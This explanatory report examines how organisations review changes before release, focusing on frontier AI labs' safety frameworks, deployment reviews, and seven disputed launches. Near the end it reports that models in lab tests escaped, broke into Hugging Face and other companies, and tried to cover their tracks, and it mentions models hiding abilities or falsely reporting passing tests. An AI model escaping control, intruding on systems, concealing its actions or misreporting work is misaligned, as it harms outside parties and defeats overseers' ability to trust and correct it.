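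Swedbank argued that its controls were adequate in general, and that several layers of staff and auditors checked whether changes had the right approvals. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures aren't enough unless the bank makes sure people follow them. None of the controls had caught the missing approval. Approvals are easiest to check when somebody has filed a request, and here nobody had. Finansinspektionen fined the bank 850 million kronor, although it treated the violation as a single event and had not investigated whether staff often bypassed the process. After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to enforce the process, which comes closer to blocking unapproved changes than its new annual training does.

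On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its protection software. The update had followed the company's approved release process, but it crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had to halt services.

CrowdStrike's update was a data file listing the suspicious behaviour its software should look for. The company tested new versions of the software itself more thoroughly, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent data files like this one to all customers at once after an automatic check, because customers needed quick protection from new attacks.

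According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the rules for these files allowed for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything as the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a particular value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read an input that didn't exist. The automatic check had passed the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs. In an earlier review, CrowdStrike said it had trusted the July file partly because previous files had worked, a mistake much like that of the Rogers risk algorithm.

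CrowdStrike decided which changes needed thorough testing by whether they were code or data, rather than by whether they could crash the computer, so a dangerous change could skip that testing without anyone evading the process. AI companies similarly have a lighter process for changing the written instructions that steer a chatbot. In May 2025, someone at xAI changed those instructions without the required review.

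CrowdStrike has since added checks and begun releasing these data files in stages, starting with a small group of computers. Staged release limits the damage from a fault even if every reviewer misses it. It would have helped CrowdStrike more than review by a change board, which would have had little reason to object to a description of another routine data file.

### What programmers find in each other's code

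DORA recommends replacing most outside approval with peer review and automated checks. In its online guidance, DORA argues that board members may be too far from a change to understand its effects, and that treating all changes alike takes attention away from the dangerous ones. It would keep the board for coordinating teams and for business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch sooner.

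Peer reviewers find fewer serious faults than programmers tend to expect. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied reviews at Microsoft, where programmers and managers said the main purpose was to find defects. Only about one in seven of the 570 review comments classified in the study concerned a defect, and most of those were small logic errors. Comments about improving the code, such as making it easier to read, were twice as common. Similarly, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) found that about three quarters of the problems reviewers identified affected how easy the code was to maintain, not what it did.

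Review comments about readability aren't box-ticking, because readable code can prevent later mistakes. But replacing a change board with peer review doesn't ensure that someone has looked for everything that could go wrong. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines may never learn that another team depends on the old behaviour.

How much reviewers take part seems to matter. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) examined three large open-source projects and estimated that parts of a program with little participation in review had up to five additional defects after release. Even code that had formally passed review did worse if hardly anyone had engaged with it. The comparison doesn't prove that more discussion would have prevented the defects, because programmers may also neglect unpopular code in other ways.

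Few people can read a 2,000-line change as carefully as a 50-line one. A study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, published by SmartBear, a seller of review software, found that reviewers reported fewer defects per line once a change exceeded roughly 200 to 400 lines, though some large changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for instance when a programmer moves old code to a new file. A 2018 study of nine million reviewed changes at Google found a median size of only 24 lines.

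### Reviewing code that AI wrote

AI coding tools have made large changes easier to produce. Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. High AI use was associated with 98% more merged changes and a 154% larger average change. If both figures apply to the same team, it has about five times as much code to review (1.98 × 2.54). Review took 91% longer, but that includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. Each line will get less attention unless the team's reviewers have five times as many hours or read much faster.

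Many programmers don't always check AI-written code before passing it to a reviewer. In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before submitting it. DORA's 2025 survey found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery and less stable software. These are again correlations, and Faros and Sonar both profit from concern about code quality. But Faros measured activity in the teams' own systems, so its figures don't depend on what developers remember or like to believe about themselves.

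One response is to have AI do some of the reviewing. When Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced an automated code reviewer in March 2026, it said that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The share of its own code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with the tool, though a person still had to approve each change.

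The low starting figure suggests that human reviewers had been approving most changes with little comment, although many of those changes may have needed none. The increase is encouraging if the comments concern real faults, and Anthropic reported that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. That figure doesn't cover faults the tool missed. To find those, Anthropic would have to plant faults in some changes or trace later failures back to code the tool had passed. Ideally, the code checked would include some written by the same AI model that the tool uses, since the model may overlook its own mistakes.

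## How do frontier AI labs review a model before release?

A *deployment review* is an AI lab's check of a model before release to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff. Its purpose is to discover abilities the model gained in training, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. No programmer wrote these abilities into the code, so a colleague can't find them by reading it, and a model that has them can still pass every software test.

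OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and the safeguards each capability requires. These are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a lab has trained a model that seems much better at biology than its last one. Testers start with *capability tests*, which might compare the model with experts at finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They often use a version that the lab has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

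The testers want to know whether the model has crossed a threshold in the framework. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so the lab infers the model's ability from how it performs on safer tasks.

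If the model may have crossed the threshold, the lab tests its safeguards. These usually include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Testers try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would, but they can miss a weakness even after many attempts. If a trick works once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who try it 1,000 times still have a 37% chance of never seeing it work, and a popular model will face far more attempts than that.

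Staff then write a risk case, an argument about how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. An internal group reads it and may ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. An executive decides whether to release the model, and the lab's board hears about the decision or can step in. The lab then publishes a *system card*, a report describing the model's tests and safeguards. Like a change board, the internal group and the executive mostly judge a description of the work, so they depend on what the testers chose to try and how candidly staff wrote it up.

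### Who advises and who decides

The three labs arrange these steps differently. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
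| Trigger | Release of a frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an existing one | Every three to six months, and when a significantly more capable model comes out | Tests suggesting that a model has reached a critical capability level |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts, and usually some outsiders | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
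| Who can overrule | The board | The board and a trust must approve certain reports; they are told about the rest | Not specified |
| Internal use | Covers significant agents that only staff use | Covers models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones | Covers large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders appointed by the chief executive, recommends safeguards. The chief executive can reject its advice, but the board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly discloses the change and judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

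Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to describing a review that can block a release. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company makes it generally available only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate. But its members work for the company, and outsiders can't easily tell how often they have sent a case back.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They then share these decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission.

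At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who decide whether to release a model also have to worry about revenue and rivals. A board can correct them only if it learns of a problem in time, and a launch may take place days after the last test.

### Models that only staff use

A model can do damage before release because employees may give it access to the lab's code and let it help train its successor. A model with bad aims could then tamper with both. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than its best public one. Anthropic also raised its rating for a category of risk that includes such tampering from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents involving its models.

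Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed. Staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination, and the deadline doesn't require Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a separate review before internal deployment and another headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The second section is in some tension with the policy's warning that capable AI systems might one day manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

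### Anthropic stops promising to pause

Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments than it does now. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

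Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic now has one list of what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to following the second list on its own. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

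The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In Anthropic's defence, earlier versions of the policy had warned that it might drop commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That warning makes the change less surprising, but it also means the promise was weakest when people would most have wanted it to hold, which was when keeping it meant falling behind other developers.

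Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both conditions look hard to meet. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes an industry in which several companies can build powerful AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his remark that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company in that position will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

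Anthropic is no longer committed to pausing, but it can still choose to, as it made explicit in version 3.1. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. If it had gone ahead instead, no employee or auditor could have pointed to a rule it had broken.

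### What replaced the promise

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes *Risk Reports* and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals against which it publicly grades itself. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

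A Risk Report covers all of the company's public models, and some internal ones, at a given date. It has to explain what the models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and why the benefits justify it. It must also describe noteworthy cases where the company departed from the safeguards in its previous report. That requirement can expose problems that a review of a single launch would miss. The August report disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The lapse lasted 11 months, though, so regular reporting caught it late.

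Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and since April 2026 they have also needed the trust's approval. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and may require this later.

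A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic has redefined twice since February. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, a field normally becomes nine times more effective each year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, making the field 81 times more effective (9 × 9). In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. It had a reason to exclude this case, since steady progress might continue without accelerating. But Anthropic wants to keep working and also decides what counts as crossing the threshold, and it was refining the definition only months before it declared the threshold crossed.

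On 9 November Anthropic wrote in a system card that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. The next day it told the US financial regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. But the rule on outside review applies to models that cross the threshold, and it isn't obvious whether a finding about future models makes any current model "highly capable".

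The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July, too late to help anyone decide whether staff should use those models.

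METR saw much more than the public did. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep rivals from learning from it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had occurred, so readers know that a knowledgeable outsider broadly agreed with Anthropic, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which might at least reduce delays.

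### Reporting a broken rule

An employee may learn of a skipped test long before any outsider does. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or by name. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person who reported it. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unfounded complaints, and it hears promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public.

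In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help people who are unsure what a rule covers and don't want to accuse a colleague just to find out.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, found in its Summer 2025 index of AI companies that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published its noncompliance policy, but AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, stresses that the policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public when AIWI wrote. Anthropic also narrowed what employees can report when it ended its commitment to pause. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release can still object, but Anthropic has no noncompliance to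 investigate unless it has broken one of its remaining rules.

### Do outside rules test the labs' own?

A company that has to follow only its own rules can comply by changing them. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The change was sensible, because the short deadline had led to rushed tests. But an auditor who checks only for compliance would record the new deadline as met and have no reason to ask whether six months was too long. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside compliance review about once a year and specifies that the review will cover procedure, not outcomes.

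Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, including risks from internal use, but largely lets the company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore about what OpenAI's own framework required. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't necessarily a breach of the law. SB 53 also imposes some duties that don't depend on a company's framework, such as reporting serious safety incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers.

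The European Union's AI Act goes further by making developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks require. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which all three labs have signed. Under the code, a company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them to the EU's AI Office, report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Officials can therefore object to the company's criteria as well as to a failure to follow them. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

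The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. If the standards require only that each company follow its own controls, the audits will resemble Anthropic's yearly compliance review. For the audits to test the controls themselves, the standards would have to let auditors conclude that a company had followed its rules but that the rules were too weak.

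## Have AI launches gone round the labs' own reviews?

Since 2022, at least seven AI launches or updates have raised the question of whether someone got round a lab's review or one of its requirements. Companies have admitted this in two cases, and the evidence in a third is sworn testimony. In the other four, outsiders compared a lab's written rules with what it released and concluded that they didn't match. The labs mostly dispute those conclusions.

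### Microsoft's test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a product. The models the board reviewed included GPT-4.

But in 2022, before the board had approved GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version on people in India through its search engine, Bing. Warren and Trahan (2024), a US senator and a House member, described the test in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Drawing on *New York Times* reporting, they wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions.

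Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026. If so, a launch could trigger a review by the joint board, but the board had no means of blocking the launch. Microsoft already had the model and ran the search engine, so OpenAI could object but evidently couldn't stop the test.

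OpenAI's directors didn't learn of the skipped review from Altman, who had spent many hours briefing them without mentioning it. According to the *New Yorker* investigation, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took a director aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. If directors don't know that a review was skipped, they can't ask why or prevent it from happening again.

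The test was probably not very dangerous. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that the model did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was concerned about the precedent, because the company would need people to follow its safety processes reliably once models became more powerful. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every product that had bypassed its safety protocols and to explain when, if ever, a product may skip review.

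### A claimed exemption

On another occasion, a model nearly missed review by the same board, according to Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In recorded testimony heard in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She answered "No" when asked whether he was telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

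Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. His account didn't match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

When Altman testified, Musk's lawyers used Murati's evidence to attack Altman's credibility. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports no specific answer from him to the claim about the safety board.

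Murati's account is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark to a journalist because she risked a perjury charge if she lied, but she also runs a company that competes with OpenAI. Even if her account is accurate, the mismatch between what Altman and Kwon said doesn't show whether Altman invented the legal advice or misunderstood it.

In either case, she heard about the exemption by word of mouth. If OpenAI had required a lawyer to sign each exemption and state the reason, she could have asked for the document. As chief technology officer, she was senior enough to question the chief executive's word and take the matter to a top lawyer. A product manager with a launch date to meet might have been relieved to hear of the exemption and not checked it.

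### A prompt that someone changed without review

xAI, Musk's AI company, steers its chatbot Grok with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people had asked about something else entirely. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts.

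xAI did not say who had made the change or why. Its promised remedies are more revealing. The company said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. The first promise implies that employees had been able to change the live prompt without a reviewer's approval, so the review had depended on people choosing to ask for it.

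xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone to confirm it.

A new prompt takes minutes to write and can change what millions of people read. But it doesn't make a model more capable, so it can easily fall outside a safety framework built around dangerous capabilities. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious changes, if xAI publishes the version it actually uses, but only after the changes have gone live.

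### Google's update to Deep Think

Labs often release improved versions of models they have already tested, and repeating every test after a small change would waste time. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

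The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher gives the group's account of the exchange in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, Google said that it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on a model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that users had therefore had access to it for a week before Google announced it.

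The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the improvement, because Deep Think uses more computing power on each question. The previous version of Deep Think scored 45.1% by Google's figures, and a rise from there to 84.6% still looks like a material increase in performance, whichever model produced it. A large gain in reasoning is a good reason to check whether dangerous abilities have grown too, even though ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure them.

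Google's first answer was therefore inadequate under its own rule, which depends on how much better the update performs. Its second answer may be a full defence if Google ran the extra evaluations before launch and they covered the dangerous capabilities in its framework. In that case, it may have done the required work without showing anyone. To settle the matter, Google would have to publish the results and test dates, and say which model it tested.

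### OpenAI's "in conjunction with"

The week before, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning that OpenAI thought it capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking. The Midas Project alleged that this rating triggered a requirement that OpenAI had not met (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group reads the framework as requiring safeguards for such a model against *misalignment*, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

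OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said proxy tests had shown no such autonomy and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

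Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The group reads the cybersecurity rating alone as enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only if it also finds that the model has long-range autonomy, which it concedes it has no definitive way to measure. Its proxy tests could miss a model that has long-range autonomy, and the model could then be released without safeguards it needed even on OpenAI's reading. The tests may be least reliable for models that hide their abilities, which the safeguards are partly meant to deal with.

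OpenAI's reviewers did consider this model, but the timing is the weakest part of the company's defence. If OpenAI found its rule ambiguous, it could have amended the rule before applying it. Instead, it clarified the rule in the same report that announced the result, when the stricter reading would have required more safeguards or a delay. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

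California can act afterwards under SB 53, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The fine for a violation would be small for a company of this size. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

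### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Even when a limit is numerical, a lab can dispute which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. One week later, by Gallagher's account, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

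This argument has some merit, since few programmers ask a coding tool the sort of question on which a chatbot might mislead the public. But coding models now do long tasks on their own and report what they have done, and a programmer who believes a false report that every test passed may release broken software. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own. xAI could also have exempted coding models in the framework, since it must have known when it published the limit that a coding model was a week from release.

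xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That is within the limit, and a single score just under a threshold proves nothing. A lab that runs its own tests could, however, repeat one until the model passes. Suppose a model's true rate of lying is 52%, and each measurement typically misses by about two percentage points in either direction. The model then has about a 16% chance of scoring below 50% on one attempt, and a 58% chance of doing so at least once in five. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a framework that gives a limit without saying how many attempts count would permit it.

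Anthropic, like xAI, has faced pressure to find that a limit doesn't apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a severe requirement gives a lab more reason to argue about whether it has been triggered, much as a longer wait for review gives a team more reason to avoid review.

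### Do selected partners count as the public?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which would use it to fix them in their own systems. Anthropic published an analysis of the model's alignment risks the same day, but some launch partners had already been using the model for weeks.

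Under the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, when Anthropic "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. If the partners' early access was a public deployment, Anthropic published this discussion late.

Critics who call this a breach rely on Anthropic's own documents. In the system card, Anthropic appears to treat the April release as a public deployment, although it only added about 40 organisations to the launch partners and ordinary people still couldn't use the model. If that counts as public, the launch partners' earlier access seems to count too. Those partners also run software that much of the internet depends on, so a badly behaved model could have done a lot of damage.

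In Anthropic's defence, "public deployment" would ordinarily mean that any member of the public can use the model. In that sense, neither release was public, and Anthropic published its analysis before it had to. The passage in the system card could be left over from an earlier plan for a general release, or just badly worded. That reading of "public deployment" is reasonable, but it leaves the policy without a clear rule for models available to outside companies but not to the public.

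A second dispute concerns use of the model by Anthropic's own staff, which began on 24 February, 42 days before the analysis appeared. Anthropic's rule for internal models required an analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic described this model's overall alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and people disagree about whether such an increase is "significant". Even if it is, the analysis met the deadline if Anthropic made its determination on or after 8 March.

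Both disputes are about when Anthropic had to publish, since it had held an alignment review before staff began using the model widely. Even some who think Anthropic broke its rule consider the breach minor. They worry more that a company that can't reliably follow a simple checklist will struggle with harder decisions under greater time pressure.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Labs can also expose outsiders to a model before releasing it. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He said the lack of safeguards was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he didn't cite a specific case.

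The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled safeguards during a test in which its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its monitoring also failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during tests that Anthropic said it ran without the monitoring and classifiers that cover its public models.

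Testers have good reason to turn off a model's safeguards, because refusals hide what it can do. But this is justified only if the model can't reach anything except its practice target. If it can reach other systems, people outside the lab face much the same danger as if the lab had released the model, but without the protections that come with a release.

These admissions are narrower than Chan's claim, because they concern tests and don't show how often staff use unprotected models for ordinary work. They don't establish evasion unless a lab skipped a review or safeguards that its rules required. But they support his doubt about whether the evaluations that labs publish before a release represent the conditions in which the models have run. Investigators may also struggle to reconstruct what happened. Manning said the models in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks,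 and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to go through the records "super, super unreliable".

### Defiance or definition?

| Case | Type of evidence | Did a review take place? | What people disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft's admission | Not before the test | Little |
| The exemption Altman claimed | Murati's sworn testimony | Yes | Whether lawyers had excused the model |
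| Grok's prompt | xAI's admission | No | Little, apart from who did it and why |
| Deep Think | Watchdog's allegation | Google says it ran extra evaluations | Whether the old evaluations were enough |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Watchdog's allegation | Yes | Whether a "High" cyber rating alone requires the safeguards |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Watchdog's allegation | Not known | Whether the limit covers coding models |
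| Mythos Preview | Critics' reading of Anthropic's documents | Yes | Whether partner access was public |

In two of the seven cases, Microsoft's test in India and the change to Grok's prompt, someone went ahead without a review that plainly applied. Neither was open defiance of the reviewers, since Microsoft at first denied its test and xAI says the change was unauthorised. The other five cases concern what had to be reviewed or what the rules required, although in Murati's case the argument was about whether the lawyers had really granted an exemption. Chan's claim isn't in the count because he didn't name a launch or a rule that a lab had broken.

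The true share of skipped reviews is probably higher than two in seven. Disputes over definitions can surface within days of a launch because anyone can compare a published framework with a system card, but a skipped review leaves no system card to compare. The public learned of the India test about two years later, with the help of a former employee. xAI's users noticed the change to Grok within hours, but only because Grok kept raising the same subject in unrelated conversations. They might never have noticed a subtler instruction.

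## When labs did hold a review, did it change the decision?

Reviewers did examine the models in the cases that follow. Whether their findings could still have stopped a launch depends on what they knew, how long they had and who made the decision.

### One week to test GPT-4o

In spring 2024 OpenAI had its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, on GPT-4o, which company leaders had scheduled to launch in May. According to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who described these events anonymously.

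OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Another anonymous source, a member of the team that ran the tests, said a week was enough to complete them but conceded that it was "just not the best way to do it". Both sides agree that the tests took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough time.

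The same team member had seen the problem coming. In April he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. OpenAI was better prepared than the story of the party suggests. The fallback made it much easier for reviewers to reject the newest version, because OpenAI could still launch something on the day.

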